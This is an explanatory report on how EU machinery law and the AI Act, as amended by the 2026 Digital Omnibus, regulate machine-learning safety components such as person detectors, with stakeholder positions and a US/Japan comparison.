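Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. They apply wherever the relevant hazard exists, and they set no performance levels or failure rates. The risk mainly determines who has to confirm that a machine meets them. Annex I lists the categories with a serious inherent risk, in two parts:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses conformity |
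|---|---|---|
| Not in Annex I | Industrial robots, metal-casting machines | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | Protective devices that detect people, hand-loaded plastics moulding machines | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover the requirements, otherwise an independent body |
| Annex I, Part A | Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in | Always an independent body |

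Products that follow a harmonised standard, a type of European standard, are presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) confirm that a Part B product needs an independent assessment if the necessary standards are late. For a machine with a built-in learning system, the independent body examines only that system.

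The Commission can move categories between the parts. It has to consider how reversible the injury is, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid harm, the same three factors used to set a performance level. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain, and both conditions apply to learned person detectors.

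### What Annex III requires of a control system

Some requirements for control systems apply to every machine. The control system must withstand foreseeable outside influences, including malicious ones, and neither a fault nor an error in its logic may lead to a hazardous situation. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must make it possible to log the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale and keep each entry for five years.

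Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy have to meet three further requirements:

1. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
2. It must record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

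Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Without this allowance, a literal reading of the ban on hazardous errors in the control logic would rule out every learned person detector, since each eventually misses someone. Engineers still need a standard such as ISO 13849-1 to work out how many dangerous failures are tolerable.

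The recording duty does not specify which data the machine must keep. If a detector stores only the message "area clear", an investigator can confirm that it missed someone but cannot replay the images to find out why. Storing ten images a second at 200 kilobytes each takes about 63 terabytes a year. Storing only ten seconds of images per approach, at 20 approaches an hour, would reduce this to 3.5 terabytes. The detector must not trigger the recording, because the people it missed would then not be recorded. The laser scanner could trigger it instead.

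The rule on power failures matters most for humanoids. An interruption of the power supply or communication link must not lead to a hazardous situation, which in practice requires a barrier or a cleared zone. To let people and humanoids share the floor, a manufacturer would have to argue that the state of the art allows nothing safer.

Annex III does not require repeatable outputs or reproducible training, and retraining does not automatically lead to a new assessment. A change made after the sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures. A factory that retrains its detector may not know whether the new network misses more people until it repeats the tests. The draft Annex 22 for medicines is stricter about retraining because it treats every retrained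 model as a change to evaluate.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Manufacturers normally freeze a network before they sell it, so its weights no longer change. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and it is disputed whether the term covers a frozen network.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that a system can have self-evolving behaviour even if it no longer learns in use, as long as it can adapt its behaviour through what it has already learned. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* applies this to models with fixed parameters that can respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading of the term.

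The wording gives manufacturers some grounds for a narrow reading, because in ordinary language a frozen network does not evolve. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests changes after the sale. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" includes frozen models fairly explicitly, whereas the Machinery Regulation uses a different term.

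But the narrow reading would leave the category almost empty. Hardly anyone would let a safety function keep learning while it protects people, and TR 5469 accepts learning in operation only for components that cannot affect a safety function. The uncertainty that justifies an independent assessment is also as great for a frozen network. Intertek's test may be too broad, because a formula with three learned coefficients also responds to new inputs, yet an engineer can check it by hand.

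The effect depends on how the detector is sold. Part B covers a camera sold separately as a device that detects people, so without a suitable harmonised standard the camera needs an independent assessment under either reading. If a robot maker builds the same network into its own robot, Part B appears not to apply, because robots are not on the list. Under the narrow reading, the maker could then assess the network itself.

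The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Until the Court rules, the broad reading is the safer choice for a manufacturer, because paying for an unnecessary assessment is less serious than putting machines on the market without a required one.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figures. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and must state them, along with the measured accuracy, in the instructions. The maker of a person detector could therefore declare its accuracy per image, which can hide a dangerous failure rate.

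A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The provider may achieve this robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes a fallback optional, although it is hard to see an alternative for a distillation column or a robot near people.

Article 15 also addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning after the sale. For example, a defect camera might add every caliper it passes to its memory of good parts. Each cracked caliper it passes would then further corrupt its training data and make it more likely to pass another. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The cybersecurity duties cover manipulated training data and inputs altered to cause errors, as in the gradient attacks on the Thales bolt detector.

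### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

Under the original AI Act, a high-risk component in a machine would have had to meet both the Act and EU machinery law directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this requirement before it took effect. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

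The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. High-risk systems in Section A products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, the requirements must come from the law on that type of product. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply, and Article 15 is not one of them.

The Commission must therefore add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which let it amend certain parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical duties, including Article 15, and its duties on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and serious-incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the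 corresponding requirements of Annex III.

The third change concerns the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, performance optimisation, quality control and a few similar purposes. The next paragraph, however, brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its supplier calls it an optimiser.

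The Machinery Regulation keeps its own, narrower definition of a safety component. It covers only components sold separately, and only if the machine could work without them or with ordinary parts in their place.

### Four components under the amended rules

A learned component in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component in the AI Act's sense and the product belongs to a category that requires an independent assessment. A recital of the Omnibus indicates that the second condition can be met even where the manufacturer may rely on harmonised standards instead of that assessment.

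The table shows which components of the caliper line would have to meet robustness requirements equivalent to those in Article 15 from August 2028, assuming the networks are frozen and built into the machines.

| Component | If people's safety depends on it | With an independent protective layer |
|---|---|---|
| Defect camera | No for hazards at the line | No |
| Process optimiser | Yes, under the broad reading of "self-evolving" | No |
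| Robot planner | Yes, under the broad reading | No |
| Person detector | Yes, under the broad reading | Probably not, if it only slows the arm to avoid unnecessary stops |

**The defect camera** may well pass the first test. A missed crack in a brake part can endanger a driver, so finding cracks is hardly a "non-safety" aspect of quality control. But the camera fails the second test because it protects nobody at the machine and inspection machines are not in Annex I. TR 5469 also gave this camera its least demanding level. The main legal protection for drivers has to come from the rules on vehicles and their parts.

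**The process optimiser** has no safety role if a separate limiter prevents overheating. If the manufacturer relies on the optimiser to keep the metal below a dangerous temperature, the optimiser performs a safety function, and under the broad reading the casting machine moves into Part A. If the manufacturer provides no protection and describes the controller purely as an optimiser, the controller might avoid the AI-specific duties, but the machine would violate Annex III's general ban on hazardous control faults.

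**The robot planner** follows the same logic. Behind a verified stop, it merely automates the work. Without one, its failure endangers people.

**The person detector** is a safety component whenever its purpose is to stop the arm to protect people. If it is sold as a separate camera, it also passes the second test under the narrow reading. If a laser scanner provides all the protection, the manufacturer can argue that the detector only improves productivity. That argument fails if the scanner's distance calculation depends on the detector slowing the arm.

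The Omnibus does not specify whether other safeguards count when judging a component's failure. The table is based on the assumption that they do. If they didn't, the optimiser and the planner would pass the first test even with a limiter or a verified stop, but they might still fail the second.

In December 2026, none of the four has to meet Article 15 or an equivalent. From 20 January 2027, the general requirements of Annex III will apply to the machines that contain them. Under the broad reading, the planner and the optimiser will also have to stay within their defined task and movement space, even if they have no safety function.

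### The trade unions' objection

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) objection to the Omnibus. They imagine a forklift whose machine-learning emergency braking system fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. They argue that the Omnibus replaces clear, directly applicable duties with rules nobody has seen yet, which could turn out weaker.

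They also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations at present, which is only partly true, because the duty to record safety decisions addresses the problem in their example. That duty may not cover a frozen network, though, and the recorded data serve only to prove conformity when a national authority asks for them. Annex III gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the data. It also has no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on the quality of training data or the declaration of accuracy.

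The delay is smaller than it may appear, because the AI Act's last duties were not due to apply until 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for other regulated products too. The additional risk for machinery is that, if the Commission is late, the AI Act's duties will apply directly to products in Section A but not to machinery such as forklifts.

Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current text covers it because an emergency brake is meant to prevent harm. Coverage is less certain for a camera that only warns the driver, because its maker may describe it as user assistance and leave the responsibility with the driver. Whether its failure "endangers" anyone then depends on how much drivers rely on the warning.

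industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, rejects the description of the move to Section B as a technical adjustment. In a letter during the negotiations, industriAll Europe argued that existing product safety law is not enough for AI risks, and that the AI Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplicate work.

### The machinery industry's case

Industry associations wanted a single assessment for each machine. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), by the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, says the aim was not deregulation. ZVEI argues that manufacturers would have had to prove compliance with overlapping requirements twice, and that too few independent bodies were approved to carry out assessments under the AI Act.

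According to ZVEI, the Commission estimates additional costs of up to €319,000 for one high-risk product, or €23,850 to €40,400 if the company can use its existing management systems. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. For a robot maker that sells 20 units of a model, the two upper figures are about €16,000 and €2,000 per robot. A maker of consumer devices could spread the same cost over many thousands of units. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims a saving of up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company, about 25 times the Commission's lowest figure.

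Both sides agree that the AI Act allowed companies to combine the procedures, but they disagree about whether this would have worked. ZVEI replies that the overlapping requirements would still have applied, and that companies could not use a combined procedure if no approved body was available. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate AI Act assessment. But if the Commission transfers the requirements in full, manufacturers will still have to test the network, document its data and monitor it after the sale, and much of the saving may prove temporary.

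VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, wanted the move to Section B, but during the negotiations it preferred the original rules to a halfway solution that might cause more confusion. It also opposed adding wording on changes to the essential requirements, the method the Omnibus now uses to preserve the level of protection.

VDMA proposed that a component should count as a safety component only if the product could function without it or with a normal component in its place. Lawmakers did not adopt this proposal, which would have aligned the AI Act with the Machinery Regulation. It could also have excluded a robot planner, however dangerous its failures, because the arm cannot work without one. The unions' concern about the definition therefore makes more sense given the proposals than given the final text.

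### The delegated act and the standards

The Commission has started work on the delegated act, according to Ståhl and Romani. Under the text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, Parliament and the Council have two months to object once they receive it, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission has to submit the act by early April 2028. Manufacturers would need it much earlier, because a detector that goes on sale in August 2028 will already have been trained and mostly tested.

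Standards are also at an early stage. In January 2025, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to cover AI safety features in machinery, with a deadline of January 2026 for the most urgent work. In April 2025, the standards bodies' representative told the Commission's expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, possibly because few machines used AI for safety. A copyright dispute was holding up the citation of European standards based on ISO texts, which make up most of the general machinery standards.

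The first harmonised standard under the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a supplier of product conformity software. EN 18286:2026 covers quality management. A company that follows it can show that it has an orderly process for testing a detector, but this creates no presumption that the detector is robust. The temporary presumption for machinery also has little to apply to yet, because Annex III will contain no specific requirements for high-risk AI until the delegated act applies. Ståhl and Romani similarly write that standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

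The Commission's guide might settle the meaning of "self-evolving" sooner, at least in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

Manufacturers cannot wait for all of this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also consider the state of science and technology. For a learned person detector, that would include TR 5469 and the published evidence on postures, clothing and correlated misses.

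### The United States and Japan

American federal law generally requires no independent assessment before an industrial machine is sold. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Federal rules also require guards on dangerous machines. For robots, companies rely largely on R15.06, a voluntary standard based on ISO 10218. A learned person detector on the caliper line has no special category under the American system, and the factory must justify its use just as it would for a light curtain.

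Japan also regulates robots mainly through duties on employers. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires a fence or an equivalent measure where a robot could endanger workers. Since 2013, the labour ministry has accepted robots without fences if a risk assessment shows that they pose no danger to people nearby. Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and use, and does not add an assessment for learned safety components. However, a Japanese or American manufacturer that sells the caliper robot in Europe must meet the Machinery Regulation.
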